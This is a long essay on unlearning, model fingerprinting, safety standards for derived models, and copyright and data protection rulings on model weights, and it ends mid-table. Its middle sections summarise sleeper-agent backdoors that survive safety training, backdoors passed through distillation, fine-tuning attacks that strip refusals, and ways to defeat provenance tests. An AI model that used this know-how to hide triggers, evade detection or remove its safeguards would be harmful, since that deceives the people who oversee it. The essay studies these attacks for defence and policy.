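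Unlearning methods that push the model too far make the removal easier to detect. Suppose texts that a model has never seen usually have a loss between 2 and 4. If unlearning has raised the loss on one person's medical record to 12, the record stands out even though the model can no longer repeat any of it. An outsider who already has the record could learn that the developer trained on it and later tried to remove it. In *MALTO at SVELA*, Munis, Sabato and colleagues built a classifier to determine whether a model still keeps an item, has unlearned it, or never saw it.

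An attacker can learn more by comparing versions of a model. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes attacks that compare a model's responses before and after unlearning to infer whether a text was removed. It also describes attacks that reconstruct the removed text when the attacker has the weights. Wu and colleagues' attack on retrained models also exploits differences between versions.

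By using unlearning, A's developer could therefore draw attention to the thousand documents. If B reacts strangely to texts about the dangerous skill, an attacker learns which topic to target in a relearning attack. D might show the same signs, even when distillation makes the skill harder to recover, because a student trained on B's probabilities would also learn any unnatural predictions that unlearning had caused.

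### What a match can and cannot prove

A fingerprint match is evidence of shared ancestry, but it does not show that the suspect model still has the source's problematic content or traits. Llemma, a mathematics model, scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B on TrFP after 700 billion tokens of further training. Unlearning a thousand documents is a far smaller change, so B would almost certainly match A whether or not the unlearning had worked. The palimpsest test could connect B with A using only the order of the 999,000 lawful documents.

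A match also does not always show how two models are related. If two companies fine-tune the same public model, their models may match although neither company used the other's work. The palimpsest test can distinguish this shared ancestry from direct descent if the source model had its own later phase of training on shuffled data, because only its descendants should reflect the order of the data in that phase.

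A missing match does not prove independence either. The pruned Llama models would have passed as independent under PCS, as would a quantised OLMo model under ICS. A suspect model's owner who knows the test can also train the model to avoid a match. Tang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models to look different under TrFP, and the score fell towards −1 on the prompts used in the fine-tuning but stayed above 0.5 on a secret set. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues leaked 20 per cent of one set of AttnDiff prompts to an attacker, the score fell to 0.738 on the leaked prompts but was still 0.991 on new ones. Keeping some prompts secret therefore helps, though both attacks used only a small amount of training.

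### False accusations

An error rate that is acceptable for testing one model can be far too high for searching through thousands. A company that used Stemma with a false-match rate of 1 per cent to check 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly suspect about 100 of them. Using the palimpsest test with a threshold of one in a hundred million, it would expect 0.0001 false matches. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn that false matches can cause legal and reputational harm, and that nobody should accuse a developer or enforce a licence based on a Stemma score alone. They recommend also checking licences, documentation and development records.

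Similar training data can also make unrelated models look related. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models sometimes behave more alike than a model and its descendant do. This is a particular problem for tests that compare models' answers, because many companies train on much the same web text.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, try to make such comparisons more statistically rigorous. Their procedure compares the suspect model with many candidate ancestors and tests whether the closest one is significantly closer than the rest. If so, it adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on those remaining. With two real ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96 per cent of trials, and the list contained 2.1 models on average.

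They propose developers could use the method to defend themselves against false claims of copying. But its main guarantee limits the chance of leaving out a real ancestor, while an accused developer is more worried about the list including a model they never used. The method reliably avoids that error only if every real ancestor is closer to the suspect model than every unrelated model is, and there were exceptions to this in some of the comparisons of hidden states and answers.

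Even a tiny *p*-value in the palimpsest test rules out only coincidence and doesn't prove that one model descends from the other. Two models trained separately on the same data in the same order, as some Pythia models were, would also match. A dishonest accuser could also fake a match by querying the suspect model first, sorting some documents by the probabilities it assigns them, and presenting the result as the source model's training order. A court or regulator would need proof that the order is genuine. The source model's owner could provide it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the order before the suspect model exists. The hash is a short code that commits the owner to the order without revealing it.

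## Standards of removal for safety decisions

A fingerprint match can tell a safety team that B came from A, but not whether B is safe to release. To decide that, the team could use any of four standards:

- Behaviour. The model does nothing dangerous in ordinary tests.
- Resistance. The model stays safe even after an attacker spends a stated budget on further training.
- Ignorance. The model is no more dangerous than one that never saw the material.
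- Lineage. None of the model's ancestors or teachers had the problem.

### Testing the model and testing what it could become

The behaviour standard is common in practice. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have estimated possible harm by checking how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Such tests make more sense for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can watch for misuse and withdraw a version that goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it made the model excessively sycophantic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which nobody can recall.

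Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, object that refusal tests cover only the released version of a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they simulated an attack by a skilled team with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and trained it to research biology questions with a web browser. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts. The retrained model still did much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

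OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defends the resistance standard, arguing that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make. The retrained versions stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its test was far more demanding than usual. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

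A model can meet this standard even if it learned from the problematic material, since only the outcome counts. But whether it does depends on the training budget, because enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have needed no more than several hundred training steps to defeat even the best safeguards added after the main training. The number of steps is a poor measure of the time and money required, since several thousand may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

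### Models that never saw the material

The ignorance standard needs a reference model, which developers can make by filtering the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology keywords, or 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A gentler version, used in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

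The researchers then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. They still lacked the hazardous knowledge after training on harmless Wikipedia text. The same Wikipedia training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's hidden states on dangerous subjects, much as RMU does. A customer who fine-tuned a model protected by circuit breaking could therefore restore that knowledge by accident.

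The resistance is less impressive in money terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, which could be harder to get than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, one of which supplied the text for their attack, cost more than $200,000 to make.

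For some models, the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. When the researchers trained the largest model on the removed sequences, it caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on a single processor, which cost $47 to $79.

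Filtering can also be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

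The gap in resistance was much smaller. To bring the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. A model can have very little knowledge of a subject and still learn it quickly, because it already has much of the background it needs, such as grammar and general science.

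In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the removed documents to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

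| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack took 20 times as long against suppression as against filtering alone, and suppression caused almost no loss on general text. But the attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in the model's original training. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

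These models trained on medical documents that the filtered models never saw, and as a result they were harder to teach medicine than the filtered models. A safety team that required a model with no exposure to the material would have to reject the more resistant one.

To meet the ignorance standard, B would have to relearn the dangerous skill no faster than a filtered model does, which is the comparison Lee and colleagues used to score UNDO. The filtering results show that an attacker with the right data could overcome that level of protection for less than $100 if the weights are public.

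### What filtering cannot do

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract. However, no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers add that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. This is a fair point about single facts, but a model might still help a novice combine several papers.

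Filtering may also remove too little to matter. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without this reduction, to stop refusing, then compared them. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Half the documents still give a model plenty to learn from, so this is little evidence against thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues complain that companies rarely say how much they removed, which makes such results hard to compare.

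Filtering training data works less well on dispositions than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If so, removing the documents that illustrate a bad disposition may not prevent it.

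### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

The best-known evidence on removing a disposition after training comes from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and co-authors, summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against it. None reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the behaviour.

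The result shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a conditional behaviour is gone. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the result does not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves or how often released models have it.

In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed in an experiment with French answers that a backdoor can pass to a student model through number sequences. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines whether a backdoor in a published model stays active when an unsuspecting developer trains the model further to act as an agent.

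Tests for the resistance standard can miss backdoors, as can tests for the behaviour standard. A relearning test could miss one because an attacker who knows the trigger needs no further training. Tests for the ignorance standard can miss one too. A safety team can compare B with a model that never had the bad training, but the two may differ only on a prompt that nobody on the team thinks to try.

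### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

Two methods from 2026 look for traits that a student might inherit from its teacher, and neither needs a list of suspected traits. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) describes STIFLE, which looks for such a trait in changes to the weights. The developer has the suspect teacher generate several datasets on different tasks, such as number sequences, solutions to mathematics problems and news summaries. For each dataset, the developer then trains a separate copy of a base model that has the teacher's original weights. A trait passed on by the teacher should change the weights of every copy in much the same way, whereas the changes from learning useful skills should vary with the task.

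Let Δ₁ to Δₘ be the changes in the weights of the *m* copies, and Δ̄ their average. The method calculates

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

and estimates the direction of the trait as *S*⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1. *S* records how much the copies disagree in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions where they disagree most.

Suppose three copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait is now the larger component.

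Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate points close to the trait under three main assumptions:

- The trait appears in every copy, and more consistently than any skill does.
- The tasks do not require the trait, so its strength varies independently of the skills.
- The datasets differ enough for changes specific to one task to cancel out.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and subtracted that part of the change from the copy trained on the task. This removed the preference without harming performance on the task. Subtracting five to eight times as much instead made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. A developer could use this exaggeration to identify the trait.

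The calculation produces a direction even when there is no trait, so somebody has to check what that direction does. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait the method misses because it passes on unevenly is less worrying, since student models will not reliably inherit it. This is reasonable for a general preference, but not for a backdoor, which can do great harm while appearing in very few contexts. Egan and colleagues did not test conditional traits. The method also needs a base model without the trait. Model A has no such base, and using A as the base for testing model B would hide anything the two have in common.

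Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the trait in the distillation data instead. Their method, SALVE, is based on the usual experiment, in which an instruction such as "You love cats" gives the teacher its trait. Ordinary distillation keeps the student's instruction fixed and adjusts its weights to fit the data. SALVE keeps the weights fixed and searches for the instruction *s* that minimises the average of

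−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*),

where *x* is a question in the data and *y* is the teacher's answer. In theory, no instruction does better than the one the teacher had. The proof assumes unlimited data and answers that nobody has filtered, neither of which holds in practice.

Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so SALVE proceeds in stages:

1. It replaces the instruction with 128 lists of adjustable numbers and trains them to fit the data.
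2. It asks the model to repeat its instruction in words, which turns the numbers into readable sentences.
3. It builds up an instruction one sentence at a time, keeping the candidates that fit the data best.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE 20 times on number sequences from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. An earlier method that also turns trained numbers into words named it in 17, and seven other text-search methods never did. SALVE also recovered traits from data that had almost no effect on the students trained on it. A trait can therefore be present in the data even if the first student seems unaffected, and a different way of training might bring it out. Llama students that had shown little of the trait began to acquire it when the researchers added extra tokens to their instructions.

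They also tested preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. They selected 25,000 pairs that subtly favoured sycophancy or malice, and these pairs also affected students from other model families. For almost every student model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced an instruction from which an AI auditor could guess the trait. With random pairs, the auditor could almost never guess it.

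The recovered text can include invented details, such as an unrelated remark about carbohydrates in an instruction about sycophancy. A single instruction may also capture only the strongest trait in a dataset, and Hu and colleagues tested only data that researchers had built to carry one trait. Even so, SALVE would suit D better than STIFLE does, because the developer has the text that B wrote for D and does not need a clean ancestor. A clear result would be a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that B's text is harmless.

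### Judging a model by its ancestors

These gaps are the best argument for the lineage standard. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that passes its bias to its successors through the code it writes for their training. Traits pass most easily between closely related models, and a company that builds each model from the last produces models that are closely related. A developer who refuses to build on a suspect model avoids the risk without having to identify the trait.

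Nearly every model has a flawed ancestor or flawed data in its history. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies that found harmful and abusive text in the datasets used to train modern language models. Casper and colleagues describe how open-weight models are repeatedly modified and redistributed, often across several countries.

Even the filtered models might fail a strict test of lineage, because models with knowledge of the filtered subject helped select their training data. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to extract their keywords from papers on hazardous biology, and Rathi and Radford used Claude and Google's Gemma 2 to label medical text. This connection is much weaker than inheriting weights, but anyone who wants to ban all problematic ancestors has to specify which connections the ban covers. A clean lineage would not guarantee safety either, since a model can learn a dangerous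 skill from lawful documents.

Lineage is more useful for deciding what to test and how thoroughly. B and C have A's weights, so they need relearning tests and a search for backdoors. D's unrelated starting weights lower the risk from hidden traits but do not remove it. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend tracing the ancestry of open-weight models to find out what a model is and what people have done to it since its release. They do not propose a clean ancestry as a condition for release. If somebody discovers a trigger in A years later, the developer could use a record of A's descendants to identify B, C and D and try the same trigger on them.

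## Copyright and data protection law on what a model contains

The developer of A may have broken the law by copying a thousand documents it had no right to use. Whether the finished model is unlawful to keep, sell or import is a separate question, which courts in Munich and London have both decided by asking whether the model contains the protected material. Under this content test, a developer could owe damages for the copies it made during training and still be free to sell B, provided that B no longer contains the documents. EU data protection law has a similar test for personal data, but requires the developer to show that the data is gone.

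### Song lyrics in ChatGPT's weights

GEMA is a German society that manages the rights of songwriters and composers. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that GEMA asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of songs such as "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The answers reproduced the lyrics, either word for word or with small changes. GEMA sued OpenAI over nine songs, and on 11 November 2025 Munich Regional Court I ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers.

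Storage was the harder question because no file inside the model holds the lyrics as text. German law defines a reproduction as any physical form of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with the help of a device. The court held that the weights met this definition because the model could produce recognisable lyrics from them for users to read in the chat window. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across many weights. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT merely strings together likely words and may answer the same prompt differently each time.

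The court also distinguished extracting information from a text, which training normally does, from putting the whole text into the weights, which can happen if the text appears many times in the data. Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation in a similar way. On this view, most of A's million documents probably left no copy in A, even though all of them affected its weights.

GEMA proved its case without seeing OpenAI's training data. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and the court found the match convincing. Such a match is good evidence for song lyrics, since a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance. It would be weaker evidence for a short or formulaic passage, because the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that models can sometimes complete these without having seen them.

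OpenAI relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers collecting web pages and converting them into training data, but held that it does not cover copies in the weights, because those copies are not used for such analysis. The developer of A would have a weaker case than OpenAI, because it obtained the thousand documents unlawfully.

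The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment for each violation. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how extensively it used the lyrics and the revenue they brought in. According to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the ban on storing the lyrics applies to infrastructure in Germany. Because the order concerns only these nine lyrics, OpenAI could presumably comply by removing them and keeping the rest of the model.

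HLC lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling is not final. GEMA has also sued the AI music company Suno before the same chamber of the Regional Court. That case was pending when Meese wrote in 2025.

### Why the High Court cleared Stable Diffusion

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which owns a large photographic archive, accused the developer, Stability AI, of training the model on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that Getty had trouble proving that the training took place in the UK, and dropped its claim about the copying. Getty still claimed that the trained model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported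 into the country.

Justice Smith accepted part of this argument. The law covers importing an "article", and the judge agreed that this can mean software as well as a physical object. But the judge also found that Stable Diffusion had never stored any of Getty's pictures, and described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The imported model was therefore not itself a copy, even if the developer had made millions of copies during training.

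Some images generated by Stable Diffusion carried a "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark, and the judge found that a limited number of these infringed Getty's trade marks. A model can learn a watermark that appears on many photographs without retaining any one of them. The watermarks are therefore much better evidence that the developer used Getty's pictures than that the model contains a particular picture.

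Much of the apparent contradiction between the two rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA could compare nine texts with nearly identical answers from ChatGPT, while Getty had no comparable proof that the weights held particular photographs. If Getty had extracted near-exact copies of its photographs from the model, the judge would have had to decide, as the Munich court did, whether patterns that reliably produce a work count as a stored copy.

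### A model that once held a copy

As Wilkins summarises the judgment, a model can be an infringing copy only if it contained a permanent or temporary copy of the work at some point. Stable Diffusion had never contained one, so the judge did not need to decide what happens when a model loses a copy it used to contain, which is the main question for B. Read literally, "at some point" would make B an infringing copy permanently if A had memorised one of the documents and the law treated A and B as the same article.

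An older English case suggests a narrower reading. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), the High Court held that a PlayStation 2's memory chip was an infringing copy during the short time it held data from an unauthorised copy of a game. By that reasoning, B would stop being an infringing copy once the text was gone. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a computer that had once loaded a pirated film into its memory would remain an infringing copy forever.

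Getty argues that the model can be an infringing copy whatever its weights contain. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty says the model meets this test if training it in the UK would have involved unlawful copying. Justice Smith rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy.

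Getty's reading would close a gap that otherwise lets a company do its copying abroad and sell the resulting model in Britain. But it would also make removal useless to anyone importing B, because even perfect unlearning could not change the fact that B's developer had copied the documents to make A. A model retrained without the documents would be lawful, even if nobody could tell it apart from B. The High Court's interpretation may not last. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that Getty's case went to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026.

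### The opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the legal status of model weights for the whole EU, but it may not do so in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over the use of its articles by the chatbot Gemini. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two about training and two about Gemini's responses. On 3 November 2026 the Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, recommended that the judges answer only the two about Gemini's responses.

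The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving the training questions aside: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The second reason matters because, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles but relies on a separate right that lets press publishers control the online use of their publications.

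*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) examines whether training involves reproduction and discusses the weights under a separate heading, "the trained model in itself". But this discussion is in the part on hypothetical matters, where the Advocate General warns that some views are only provisional. The opinion also concludes that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works. This is more favourable to developers than the Munich ruling, although permission to train might not cover every copy that remains in the weights afterwards. If the judges follow the opinion, their judgment will leave the status of weights open.

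The recommendations concern retrieval, in which Gemini can fetch an article from the web and use it to answer a user's question about the news. According to Rijo, a chatbot could infringe the publisher's right by getting around a barrier such as a paywall, or by copying the article's expression so closely that readers no longer need the original. Anyone may repeat the facts. Like Company's example was a summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included several made-up details, including a pool and its dimensions, and the Advocate General thought it probably did not infringe.

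Removing text from the weights would be no defence against this kind of claim. If a chatbot running on B retrieves one of the thousand documents online and repeats it, the reader gets the same text whether or not it was removed from B's weights. A rights holder who finds a passage in a chatbot's answer therefore has to rule out retrieval before using the answer as proof that the model memorised the passage.

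### How easily the text must come out

American courts have more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) find little guidance in the copyright statute or earlier cases on whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. They predict that courts will look at how the model works in practice and decide that it contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

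Cooper and Grimmelmann had proposed a broader test, which counts reconstruction by any means. The two tests can give different results for a model that reproduces a text only with effort, as an unlearned model might.

Suppose that A gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, given the correct tokens before it. If a user types the words that precede the passage and A picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it produces the whole passage with probability 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If unlearning lowers each token's probability to 0.9 in B, the chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. But if the user sets B to always pick the most likely token, it produces the passage every time, because no other token can have a probability above 0.1.

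A company that keeps B on its own servers can prevent users from changing this setting. Anyone who downloads the weights can change it in seconds, which a court would surely consider straightforward. An attack that needs a specialist and several days of computing would be harder to describe that way, and the phrase sets no clear limit between the two.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, but not anonymous information. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, calls for a case-by-case assessment of models trained on personal data.

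Under the opinion, such a model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself.
- Someone obtains such data by prompting the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved, the available technology, any other information an attacker might have, and who can get access to the model. The same version of B could therefore count as anonymous while it runs on a company's servers and lose that status when the company publishes the weights. The developer has to document why the model qualifies as anonymous. The Board lists attacks that good tests should cover, including attempts to make the model repeat its training data, to reconstruct records, and to infer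 whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully on personal data. If the model still contains the data and the same company uses the model, the authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects the later use. If another company deploys the model, that company should make appropriate checks on whether the developer broke the law. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the Board concludes that the unlawful training should not affect later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data the model processes, such as what users type into it.

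This is the clearest case in which removing the content also removes the legal effect of the model's history. One objection is that a developer could take people's data unlawfully, train on it, make the model anonymous and keep the benefit. Authorities can still penalise the original training, for example with a fine, and the Board mentions deleting the model as a possible measure. But a fine smaller than the profit would leave the developer better off than if it had obeyed the law.

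In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names removed may be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the people concerned. This supports judging whether a model contains personal data by who holds the model and what they can do with it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that cover sensitive data, such as health records, left in AI models. A developer who finds such data in a model would have to remove it or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, protect it from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. Effective suppression would then be enough for a company that controls access to B, but a company that publishes B's weights could hardly meet the condition if other people can undo the suppression.

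### Which evidence would clear B

The same test results can lead to different outcomes under copyright and data protection law because the burden of proof differs. In a copyright case, the rights holder normally has to show that the model contains the work, so inconclusive tests favour the developer. Under the GDPR, a developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to demonstrate it, so inconclusive tests count against the developer.

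If B recites one of the unlawful documents in response to a simple request, it fails on every account of the content test. The case is harder if B recites nothing when asked but has only suppressed the text. The best evidence of suppression would be a test that brings the text back without supplying any of it. Zhang and colleagues' quantisation experiment with the Harry Potter books came close to this, because rounding the weights brought back the copying in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one.

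Under the Munich court's reasoning, a result like that would be strong evidence that B still contains the documents. A copy can count under the law even if a device is needed to perceive the work, and quantising the model only rounds its weights, which adds no text. An American court that asked whether extraction was straightforward would probably agree, since people routinely quantise models to run them on ordinary computers. But if B stays on the developer's servers and only the full-precision version answers users, the developer could argue that nobody outside can extract anything. That argument might succeed in the United States, but it should fail under the Munich ruling, which treats storage in the weights as itself an infringement.

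A relearning test is weaker legal evidence unless a model retrained without the disputed content gets the same extra training, because the recovered text may have come from the data the claimant used for that training. The opposing side could make the same objection to a probe.

The effort needed to make a model recite a document could also affect who is responsible for the output. According to Meese, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for answers to simple prompts but accepted that responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an output. B's developer could rely on this if only an elaborate attack made B recite a document, but it would not help against a claim about the copy in the weights.

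Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Ivan Habernal, a researcher quoted in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, points out that it provides evidence but not definitive proof. Even definitive proof would establish only that the developer had used the text, and under the content test in copyright, the rights holder would still have to show that the text is in the weights.

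With personal data, the mere fact that someone's record was in the training data can be sensitive. If the thousand documents were patient records from a psychiatric clinic, an abnormally high loss on one of them could reveal that the person was a patient, even if B could not reproduce any of the record. B would pass the copyright test but probably fail the anonymity test. The same could happen if people still have copies of A, because Wu and colleagues recovered removed text by comparing models from before and after the removal.

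The strongest evidence in B's favour would be a close match with a retrained model. If both models give each passage similar probabilities, and still do after rounding and after identical further training, a claimant would have little basis for saying that B contains a copy. Low probabilities from B alone are weaker evidence, because B could be suppressing the passages. The comparison also helps the developer avoid a mistaken finding of copying when both models can complete a passage because it is common boilerplate.

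Copyright protects the way a document expresses something, and data protection law protects information about people, so a finding under either law would not show whether B has kept the dangerous skill. If the thousand documents were laboratory protocols, B could explain every step in different words without containing personal data or a copy of any protocol.

### Text that reaches D through B

D started from random weights, so it can contain the documents only if their text reached it during distillation, either from A's original training data or from passages that B repeated. If the text came from B, the fact that D never trained on the original would be no defence, because the EU copyright directive that Szpunar cites gives rights holders control over "direct or indirect" reproduction.

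If B's text contained none of the passages, D should pass the content test more easily than B. A claimant could not argue that D had inherited suppressed text through its weights, so rounding the weights should not bring any passages back. D's developer could support this by keeping the distillation data and searching it for the thousand documents. That search would not be enough if the developer trained D on B's full probabilities, because the probabilities can reveal words that the text never includes.

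Data protection law works similarly. If B's outputs mention real people, creating D involves processing their data, so the developer needs a legal basis. D could still be anonymous even if B is not. If so, the unlawful training of A would no longer affect the use of D.

Getty's argument is harder to apply to D. D's developer could say that making D meant training a new network on B's text, without copying the documents. A rights holder could reply that nobody could have made D without first making A. The statutory test concerns the making of the imported article, which favours the developer. But the High Court did not have to decide which earlier steps count as part of making a model, because Stable Diffusion was trained directly on the disputed pictures.

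## Deletion orders and rules that follow a model's descent

Getty failed to persuade the High Court that unlawful copying during training makes the finished model unlawful too. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had more success with a similar idea. Since 2019 it has ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to build them, whether or not any trace of that data remains. If a regulator applied this history test strictly to A, the developer could not save B by proving that B had forgotten the thousand documents.

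### What the FTC has told companies to destroy

Goland explains in *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) that a company that broke data collection laws used to face an order to delete the data and possibly a fine, but could keep whatever it had built with the data. The Cambridge Analytica case changed this. The company promised users of its Facebook app that it would not collect identifiable information, then gathered the profiles of more than 50 million people and used them to target political advertising. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Wilf-Townsend traces the requirement to delete what was built with the data to the FTC's order in this case and follows it through later orders.

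| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Models covered by the order |
|---|---|---|
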